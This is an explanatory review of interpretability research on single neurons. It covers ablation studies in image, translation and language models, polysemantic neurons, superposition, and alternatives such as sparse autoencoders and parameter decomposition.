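In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) later used a similar model to predict people's brain scans. Human raters could interpret most of the features the model had learned, and these features predicted the scans well. This extends the approach to humans but not the claim about single neurons, because each point in a brain scan combines the activity of a very large number of cells.

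### Why the findings differ

The four DeepMind studies measured different things:

| Study | What the units responded to | What the researchers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | one class of image | single units, and growing groups in random order |
| Banino and colleagues | a hexagonal pattern of places | a quarter of the goal code at once |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | a situation in the game | no single units |
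| Higgins and colleagues | a feature of a face | nothing |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested different things. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units are more important than others, while the capture-the-flag and face studies tested whether single units carry information that people can describe. Both results can hold in the same network, because a unit can track a stolen flag perfectly and still be dispensable.

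Apart from Morcos and colleagues, only Banino and colleagues compared the damage from deleting different kinds of unit, and they deleted 64 units at once. In image classifiers, too, selective units often look more important when they are deleted in groups. Amjad and colleagues found this within layers, and Ranadive and colleagues found it in the last module of their network. The result for grid-like units agrees with some of the evidence from image classifiers, so we don't need to assume that navigating agents work differently.

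Whether these units count as highly selective also depends on how selectivity is defined. Suppose we divide the arena into 100 squares and treat each as a class. A unit that is equally active in 30 squares and silent in the rest has a selectivity index of 0.55, while a unit active in only one square scores 1. By the 2018 measure, then, a grid-like unit is less selective than a place cell. The agent with grid-like units also outperformed the agent that received place cell activity, which fits the 2018 finding better than it fits the idea that the most selective units are the most useful. The flag units would score highly if we treated game situations as classes, but the agent's outputs are movements, and Morcos and colleagues had tested selectivity only for output categories.

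There is good evidence that the training objective affects whether single units are easy to describe. Higgins and colleagues trained a classifier with the same encoder design and the same faces as the β-VAE, but had it identify each face instead of redrawing it. Its units aligned significantly less well with the neurons. The β-VAE's objective directly rewards separating features, whereas a classifier can mix them as long as later layers can still identify the face. This may explain why describable units are easier to find in some models, but it doesn't show whether those units matter more.

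The task probably plays a part too. Whether an opponent has taken the flag is a single fact that affects many decisions, so it may be efficient for an agent to dedicate a unit to it. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Jaderberg and colleagues found that this separation of game states was clearer in their full agent than in other agents that played the same game.

A direct comparison would require deleting the stolen-flag unit and checking whether the agent still chases the opponent who has the flag. Overall win rate would be too coarse a measure, as average accuracy was for image classifiers, where it hid damage to single classes. Researchers would also have to delete other units with similar activity levels, and groups of units that carry the same information, to find out whether the selective unit matters more to this behavior than the others or is merely the easiest to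 name.

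## Removing single neurons from language models

Researchers testing whether the 2018 result holds for language models must first decide what counts as a selective neuron in a system that outputs words instead of a short list of classes. Teams have used different definitions, and the effects they report range from nothing measurable to the loss of almost all of a model's ability to answer trivia questions.

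### The sentiment neuron

For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a model at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time, kept a running summary in 4,096 units, and predicted the next byte. The training data had no labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

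Radford and colleagues then ran film reviews through the model and trained a simple classifier on the units' final values. A threshold on one unit alone separated positive from negative reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They concluded that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

That doesn't follow, because the other 4,095 units might hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by training new classifiers without the sentiment neuron on four sets of reviews:

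| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron raised accuracy slightly on one dataset and lowered it by about half a point on the others. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Only about 2% of these random groups would have included that neuron.

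They thought this agreed with the 2018 study, but they had removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. Their experiment shows that other units also carry information about sentiment, but not whether the model uses the sentiment neuron to predict text.

Radford and colleagues had some evidence that the sentiment unit influences the text the model writes. When they fixed the unit at 1, the model wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it wrote mostly negative ones. But forcing a unit to an extreme value may have a large effect even if its ordinary variation matters little.

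### Neurons in translation models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) deleted neurons from networks that translate between English, French and German. They found neurons that responded to the names of months, negation, numbers or a word's position in the sentence.

They ranked the neurons in two ways. For the linguistic ranking, they trained a classifier to predict properties such as part of speech from the neurons' activations, and put the neurons with the largest weights first. For the cross-model ranking, they trained three networks on different data and looked for neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in another network. They reasoned that anything important to translation would appear in more than one network.

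Dalvi and colleagues set the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking, about 2.5% of the total, to zero. This lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. Deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. Deleting neurons in the order of the linguistic ranking did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. Neurons selective for linguistic features therefore mattered more than the least important neurons, but the study did not compare them with randomly chosen ones, so we can't tell whether they mattered more than average.

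Another of their experiments shows why training a new classifier, as Donnelly and Roegiest did, can hide damage. A classifier using all the neurons in a translation network identified English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When the researchers zeroed all but the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons, accuracy fell to 15.8%. When they trained a new classifier on that same 10%, it reached 80.6%. Those neurons still contained information about parts of speech, but the original classifier had not learned to use it. A language model that loses a neuron is not retrained either, so it is in the same position as the original classifier.

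The sentiment and translation experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used recurrent networks, which process text step by step, whereas most current language models are transformers.

### Self-repair

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which contains the units that researchers usually call neurons. Both add their output to a running total:

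new total = old total + attention output + feed-forward output

The model uses the final total to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Because the outputs add up, a researcher can calculate how much each part of the model contributes directly to a token's score.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) compared this direct contribution with the effect of ablation. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, this lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect a drop at least as large as that contribution, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

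The later layers had changed what they did. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some feed-forward layers that normally lowered the score also lowered it by less. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Dropout can't have caused the effect, because they had trained the model without it.

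Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score for "baseball". When we ablate that layer, a later attention layer adds 1.5 more than before and a feed-forward layer subtracts 0.8 less. The score falls by only 3 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Someone who measured only this drop would think the layer contributed less than a quarter of what it does in the intact model.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The component may do little, or it may do a lot and later layers make up for its loss. Redundant units in image networks are already active before the damage, whereas in self-repair the later layers change their behaviour only after it. However, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers and found only partial compensation. Their experiments don't show that a transformer also repairs the loss of a single neuron.

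### Twenty-eight neurons

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used a method from brain imaging to identify language-selective neurons in language models. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity during language tasks with activity during a control task, and the study made a similar comparison in the models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that these neurons were causally involved in language tasks, but that the approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

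*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a larger effect from removing far fewer neurons. The paper is mainly about choosing training texts, but it includes a deletion experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers measured the average size of each neuron's output on 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short story, and on 10,000 random inputs. They selected the 28 neurons with the largest difference between the two averages (a table heading gives the number as 25) and set their outputs to zero. For comparison, they did the same with 28 random neurons and with 28 that had large outputs in general.

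| Neurons set to zero | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 36.3% | 60.6% |
| 28 at random | 66.9% | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| 28 with the largest outputs | 67.0% | 36.2% | 60.3% |
| 28 with the largest difference | 52.9% | 2.0% | 42.8% |

The neurons with the largest difference made up about 0.006% of the model's neurons, yet removing them lowered average accuracy by 17.8 points. Neurons with generally large outputs were no more important than random ones. This looks like the opposite of the 2018 result, since the important neurons were those that distinguished between kinds of input.

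The researchers picked these neurons for their response to HellaSwag, a test of story completion, but deleting them did much more damage on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, so they were not specialized for completing stories. They may respond to something that many test questions share, such as the format, and the model may need that signal to answer questions at all.

### Importance scores that do not replicate

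In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) asked whether the importance of single neurons can be measured. The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers. Mishra had the model solve school mathematics problems and measured how much removing neurons raised the loss on the written reasoning.

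If these scores reflect something real about the neurons, different sets of problems should produce similar rankings. Mishra therefore split the problems in half, scored the neurons on each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, hardly better than chance. It was −0.366 for groups of 3, 0.367 for groups of 30, and 0.781 for groups of 100.

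Removing a single neuron changed the loss too little to detect. The median change was 0.000024, while a disturbance no larger than a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001. Larger groups probably gave more consistent scores because removing more neurons has a larger effect, while the rounding error doesn't grow, since each deletion involves only one measurement regardless of group size.

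Mishra also argues that the effects of single neurons cancel out. Deleting a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups. But when Mishra deleted the neurons one at a time and added up the changes in loss, the sum was negative in all 50 groups, as if deleting a single neuron usually lowered the loss.

This is weak evidence for cancellation, because the single effects were too small for Mishra to measure reliably. A constant error of −0.00002 in each measurement, too small to notice, would add up to −0.002 over 100 neurons. All 50 sums also had the same sign, which seems more typical of a systematic error than of neurons that happen to offset one another.

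In another experiment, closer to the 2018 question, Mishra ranked neurons by their importance to reasoning, and separately by how much more important they were to reasoning than to a matched task without reasoning. Deleting the top 1% of neurons in the first ranking raised the loss by 0.70, and deleting the top 1% in the second raised it by 0.42. Deleting random groups, even larger ones, raised it by at most 0.085. So reasoning-specific neurons mattered less than the most important neurons overall, but much more than typical ones. The first ranking had an advantage because Mishra built it to predict damage.

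### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire. Its researchers had asked a large Qwen model a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 selected neurons changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not change it. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change needs and whether their effects are additive. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, few enough to test every one.

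The experiments measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. When the margin is below zero, the wrong answer scores higher. If changing one neuron lowers the margin by 1 and changing another lowers it by 2, changing both should lower it by 3, provided the effects are additive.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected twelve neurons that had a large effect when set to zero. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons made almost no difference. The sum of the neurons' individual effects accounted for 99% of the variation between subsets.

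When Yavuz gave these neurons the values they had for other capital-city questions, the margin hardly changed, even though the neurons looked important for knowing capitals by the usual standards. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by only 0.12, much like the unit imagined earlier that outputs 5 for every photograph. Setting such a neuron to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, but it doesn't remove information about Paris.

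The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify the main character as Simba, then identify Scar as the killer of Simba's father. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and, for each question, replaced the values of twelve selected neurons with those they had when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

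In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba" in this example. Replacing twelve random neurons never had this effect. In 8 of the 28 cases, replacing a single neuron was enough, and no case needed more than eight. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's original margin was small, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small margin after seeing some of the results.

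The effects were less additive than in the first experiment. On average, changing a subset of the neurons lowered the margin by about 80% of the sum of their individual effects. The twelve neurons were also much more specific, with only a small effect on other two-step questions. Still, giving them values from an unrelated question produced about half the usual effect, so part of the change came from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

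### Deleting neurons across four domains

Han and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the effects of deleting neurons on 46 tasks in six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on the brain network that people are thought to use for each.

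Each problem came in two versions with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance as:

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer

The sensitivity is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on one version and 1.5 on the other, and the sensitivity is 0.4, its importance is 0.2. A neuron that responds identically to both versions has an importance of 0, however strongly it responds.

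For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is well over a thousand in models of this size. They replaced these neurons' activations with the values for the alternative version and tested the model on every other task:

| Domain of the deleted neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
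| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Han and colleagues report similar results when they replaced the activations with zero or the mean, so the choice of replacement values can't be the main explanation for the contrast. It could still have exaggerated the contrast, because a neuron that tracks grammar should respond almost identically to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Swapping one value for the other therefore changes little, even if the model uses the neuron for arithmetic.

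These results show that large language models depend on largely different groups of neurons for different kinds of task, since deleting the neurons chosen for one domain did little damage in others. The damage within each domain is less informative and is partly a check that the method works, because the researchers chose the neurons for their importance. For the same reason, the results do not show that selective neurons matter more than others.

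### How the results fit together

None of these experiments repeats the 2018 test of class selectivity. Mishra's measurements suggest that a direct repetition in a language model would run into trouble, because most single deletions would have no detectable effect to compare. The newer experiments differ from one another as well:

| Study | Neurons chosen for | Number removed | Replaced with | Effect measured on |
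|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* | different output on HellaSwag and random inputs | 28 | zero | accuracy on six tests |
| Mishra | nothing (single neurons and groups) | 1 to over 100 | not stated | loss on written reasoning |
| Yavuz | effect on one question | 1 to 12 | zero or values from other questions | margin between two answers |
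| Han and colleagues | estimated importance to one task | 0.1% of all neurons | values from an altered problem | accuracy on 46 tasks |

Whether a deletion seems to matter can depend on the measure used. In Yavuz's experiment on capitals, zeroing twelve neurons lowered the margin by 27% but left it positive. The model still ranked the correct answers highest, so its accuracy on the same questions would not have changed. Removing single neurons changed some answers in the two-step experiment partly because the models were less certain to begin with.

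The two studies also use "selective" differently. The 28 neurons distinguished HellaSwag from random inputs, whereas Han and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish two versions of the same problem. A neuron that is highly active for every test question and silent for other text would be selective in the first sense but not the second. Such a neuron carries no information about which answer is correct, but deleting it could still harm the model's performance on every test, which is roughly what happened with the 28 neurons.

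If the 28 neurons are of this kind, setting them to zero would remove a signal that later layers rely on, while giving them values from other HellaSwag questions would leave it in place, as it did for the neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capitals. The 17.8-point loss shows that the model can't work normally with these neurons at zero, but not that they help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

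The large effect of 28 neurons is compatible with Mishra's finding that the importance of single neurons can't be measured reliably. Mishra's correlation describes neurons in general, while the 28 were extreme cases picked from the whole model. Suppose we rank 1,000 neurons by importance on each half of the data, and the top 20 keep the same places in both rankings while the other 980 are ordered randomly. The expected rank correlation is then about 0.059, the same as Mishra's figure. This doesn't show that Mishra's model contains such neurons, but a correlation that low can occur even if a few neurons matter a great deal and most have no measurable effect on their own.

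## What the 2018 result anticipated about polysemantic neurons and superposition

After 2018, two further doubts about interpreting neurons one at a time became prominent. A single neuron may have several unrelated meanings, and the inputs that activate a neuron most may give a false idea of what it responds to. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind had tested a different question, whether selective units matter more than others, although either doubt can sound like a restatement of their result.

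### A neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, an early version of the Inception classifier described above. The work was part of OpenAI's "Circuits" project, named after the groups of connected neurons the researchers hoped to explain. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that it was not detecting something cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic.

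A neuron can respond to images that look different without being polysemantic, as long as they all show the same kind of thing. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations separately, and this neuron combines them.

The selectivity index can't capture this distinction. The unit that responded equally to cats and dogs scored 0.8, and a unit that responded equally to cats and trucks would also score 0.8.

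Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to explaining a network through its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and Olah and colleagues point out that we can't consider these one by one.

### When the strongest examples mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the usual way of finding out what a neuron means, which is to look at the inputs that activate it most. BERT, a language model from Google, can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

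The text that activated neuron 221 most differed across datasets, which made the neuron harder to interpret than it first seemed. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

Other neurons behaved in the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how they had chosen each set:

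| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values on one neuron | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is poor evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent that pattern.

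The researchers traced the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's 768-dimensional space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction within one region are often neighbours and resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Italy are mostly German-speaking and those in Norway are mostly fishing villages, although latitude doesn't measure language or fishing.

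Some of the neurons did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of words and neurons, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. Most of these words were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "that", which an annotator reading ten sentences would be unlikely to notice.

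### Three doubts that can come apart

Three invented neurons show that each doubt can apply without the other two:

| What is in doubt | Effect of deleting the neuron | What the neuron responds to | Its strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its importance | none, because other neurons also detect cats | cats | cats |
| Whether it has one meaning | severe | cats and cars | cats and cars |
| Whether the examples are representative | severe | all questions | questions about songs |

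The last neuron has a single meaning and the network depends on it, but a researcher who tested it only on text from a music forum might mistake it for a song detector. Testing it on a second collection of text would correct the mistake. The strongest examples for the cat-and-car neuron already show what it responds to, so more text would not help there.

Ablation shows only how important a neuron is to the network. Deleting the song-and-question neuron would show that the network needs it, regardless of how the researcher had labeled it. If deleting a neuron reduced accuracy on both cats and cars, that would not prove the neuron is polysemantic, since deleting a neuron that detects shiny round shapes might have the same effect.

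### How three features fit into two neurons

Olah and colleagues also found a clue to why polysemantic neurons form. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing can't be due to difficulty telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for other tasks.

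In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in very small networks. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, and assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent fur, wheels and water. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two. In this example, activations can be negative:

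| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Water | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Either neuron would confuse someone who studied it alone, because neuron 1 reacts to all three features and neuron 2 reacts to wheels and water in opposite ways. But each feature produces a different pair of activations, so the layer as a whole distinguishes all three.

A later layer can recover the features by comparing the activations with each feature's direction. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's table entry for that neuron and adds the results to get a score. If only wheels are present, wheels score (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1, while fur and water each score about −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero leaves only wheels.

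The method fails when several features are present in the same image. If an image contains fur and wheels, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and both features score 0.5 instead of 1. If it contains all three features, the activations cancel out and every score is zero. When each feature is present in 5% of images, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 0.7% of images. When each is present in half the images, two or more occur together in half the images. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, meaning those that are usually absent.

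Elhage and colleagues observed this dependence when they trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

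A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. With a small amount of interference between features, it can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but they acknowledge that it is very unclear how far results from toy models apply to real networks.

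### Mixed neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that features may be rotated relative to the neurons. If two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The two units described earlier that mixed brightness and roundness were an example of this.

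Whether features line up with neurons depends partly on the design of the layer. Elhage and colleagues expect some pressure towards alignment where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, as in a convolutional layer. They say such a layer has a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with its individual axes.

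BERT's 768 numbers come from such a running total. By this account, the BERT study's finding that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons is unsurprising. The finding may not extend to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. In the image networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, where the activation function does act on each unit, deleting a unit damaged single classes more than deleting a random direction did. The warning about top examples still applies to both kinds of network, because it concerns how researchers choose evidence.

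### What the DeepMind researchers foresaw

Morcos and colleagues warned against relying on highly selective units, and their definition of a single direction included weighted combinations of units. They also connected their result to recordings in which neuroscientists could read task information from populations of neurons that were not very selective individually. These are all reasons to look beyond single neurons, but the paper does not explicitly recommend studying populations. Two of its authors discussed ways to do so in their review with Macke later that year.

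The 2018 study treated unselective units as carrying information about several classes. It did not consider that such a unit might be a mixture of clean features that researchers could separate. In the example with fur, wheels and water, the study's description would be correct for both neurons but would miss the three directions that make the layer easy to understand. The researchers deleted units and added noise in random directions, but did not look for directions with a clear meaning.

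Removing a feature's direction can be much more informative than deleting a neuron. If we delete neuron 2 in the example, wheels and water both give activations of −0.5 and 0, so the layer's output no longer distinguishes them. An experimenter who deleted only neurons might conclude that wheels and water are somehow connected. If we instead remove the wheels direction and leave everything at right angles to it intact, the score for wheels falls to zero, while fur and water each keep three-quarters of their original score.

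The neuroscience behind the 2018 study may have made this idea less obvious. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity mixed selectivity. But Rigotti and colleagues valued mixed neurons because the mixing helps with a task, as when the product neuron signals that a picture and a tone are both present. In superposition, the mixing is a drawback that comes with representing more features. Researchers who see mixing as useful in itself have less reason to try to unmix the neurons.

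Superposition might help explain why selective units were no more important than others. If a layer spreads 20 features evenly over 20 neurons, deleting one neuron weakens every feature by 5%, which adds up to one whole feature. Deleting a neuron that represents only one feature also removes one whole feature. The average damage over all inputs could therefore be similar, although the damage from deleting the dedicated neuron would be concentrated in a few classes, as it was for the bed unit. This calculation assumes an idealised layer, and it doesn't explain why more selective units were less important in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

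### Turning the doubt into a programme

Morcos developed the criticism further with his Facebook colleague Leavitt in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which argues that researchers rely too much on intuition and striking images. In their view, a picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

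They illustrate the first with an example from Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron detects images of random static. A method that generates the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all such images. But no real image of static looks like that. In a space with many dimensions, almost all random images lie far from their average, much as a soap bubble's material lies in its skin and not at its centre.

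Leavitt and Morcos then show how to make a claim testable. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to disprove. Researchers could test whether such neurons exist, but they would learn little about what the neurons do by finding them. A better prediction is that deleting them lowers accuracy, which is close to what the 2018 study tested for class selectivity.

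Their strongest version compares single neurons with directions that combine several neurons. If single neurons matter, deleting those that detect curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combined direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than deleting single neurons does. They did not run this experiment, but it would directly test for the kind of representation that superposition involves.

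Leavitt and Morcos conclude from the deletion experiments and their own work with the selectivity regulariser that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". They recommend studying representations distributed across many neurons and developing tools to make them easier to understand. Their call to move beyond single neurons is much more explicit than anything in the 2018 paper. Some of the evidence in their essay is weaker than they imply. For example, they say Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the sentiment neuron, but that study removed it only from the inputs to a separate classifier.

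### The case for studying neurons

Olah and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson in the same year. They reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and believed that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves in an early layer of InceptionV1.

The researchers gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images generated to activate them contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. They respond to artificial drawings of curves at the right angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped responding as the detector for the next angle started. The incoming weights make each neuron respond to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one, and later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals. Finally,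 the researchers set the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the new neurons behaved much like the originals.

This evidence goes well beyond a few top examples. The hand-set weights are especially convincing because a wrong explanation would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. But none of the seven arguments measures how much accuracy the network loses without the curve detectors. They show what the curve detectors do and which later neurons use them, not whether the curve detectors are more important than neurons that nobody can describe.

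The curve detectors are also compatible with the DeepMind result. Like the vertical edge detector, they probably have low class selectivity, so a network could depend heavily on them even if class-selective units were unimportant.

Olah and colleagues also describe neurons that puzzled them at first but turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Such neurons help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A neuron may therefore be confusing only because nobody has yet thought of the right description. This is another reason not to follow the DeepMind blog post in treating unselective units as uninterpretable.

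The claim that most neurons are understandable rests largely on the researchers' experience with one network, and they offered only anecdotal evidence that the same features appear in others. Two years later, however, Elhage and colleagues, with Olah as the corresponding author, wrote that neurons in large language models seem to match clean features only rarely.

### Anticipation and influence

Some later doubts resemble the 2018 result without being based on it. Olah and two colleagues discussed the cat-and-car neuron in a 2017 article on feature visualisation and concluded that neurons may not be "the right semantic units" for understanding a network. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* quotes this passage. The 2017 article came out about half a year before the DeepMind study appeared at its conference, and the study does not cite it.

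*Zoom In* cites the DeepMind study as part of a sceptical literature that Olah and colleagues wanted to answer. It summarises one strand of that literature as the view that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones, and adds that many of the sceptical papers are more nuanced than their reputation. So the 2018 result did influence the Circuits work, at least as an objection, but Olah and colleagues developed their account of polysemantic neurons from their own observations.

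Bolukbasi and colleagues do not cite the 2018 study. They place their work among studies that interpret neurons by the inputs that activate them most strongly, including the 2017 article and *Zoom In*. Elhage and colleagues credit the idea of superposition to earlier speculation by interpretability researchers. They also note its close links to distributed and population codes in neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Neuroscience therefore contributed to both lines of work, which could make them look alike even if neither influenced the other.

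The 2018 study most clearly influenced Morcos's own later work on the selectivity regulariser and the essay on falsifiability, both of which came after he had left DeepMind. *Zoom In* links the Circuits researchers to DeepMind by thanking Tom McGrath, later the first author of the Hydra effect study, for pointing out that interpretability resembled what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm. The acknowledgement does not concern selective units, and neither it nor a shared employer is evidence that DeepMind's later interpretability research grew out of the 2018 study.

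### What to study instead of neurons

If a layer represents features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most popular approach is sparse dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This small additional network learns a long list of directions and is trained to rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would learn three directions and represent the activations −0.5 and 0.87 as the "wheels" direction at strength 1.

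*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) summarises several objections to this approach. The approach ignores how features are arranged relative to one another, although the pentagons and triangles in the toy models suggest that the arrangement is not arbitrary. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, so the method doesn't determine how many features there are. It also decomposes the network's activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them.

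Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results with sparse autoencoders in 2025. Such results can mean that the method fails to find the right directions, that clean directions don't exist, or that they exist but aren't useful for the task. They do not by themselves count against superposition.

Others have returned to using ordinary neurons as the units of analysis, known as the neuron basis, and the research organisation Transluce has presented evidence in favour of this approach. It doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning. The cat-and-car neuron is ambiguous in general, but when the input is a photograph of a car with no cat, we know which meaning applies. Neurons could therefore be practical for explaining one answer at a time, even if they are poorly suited to describing the whole network.

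Bushnaq and colleagues propose dividing up the weights instead. They write each table of weights in a network as a sum of simple parts:

output of one part = U × (V · input)

Each part measures how far the input points in direction V, then adds that amount of direction U to the output. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. There can be more parts than neurons, so the method can handle superposition.

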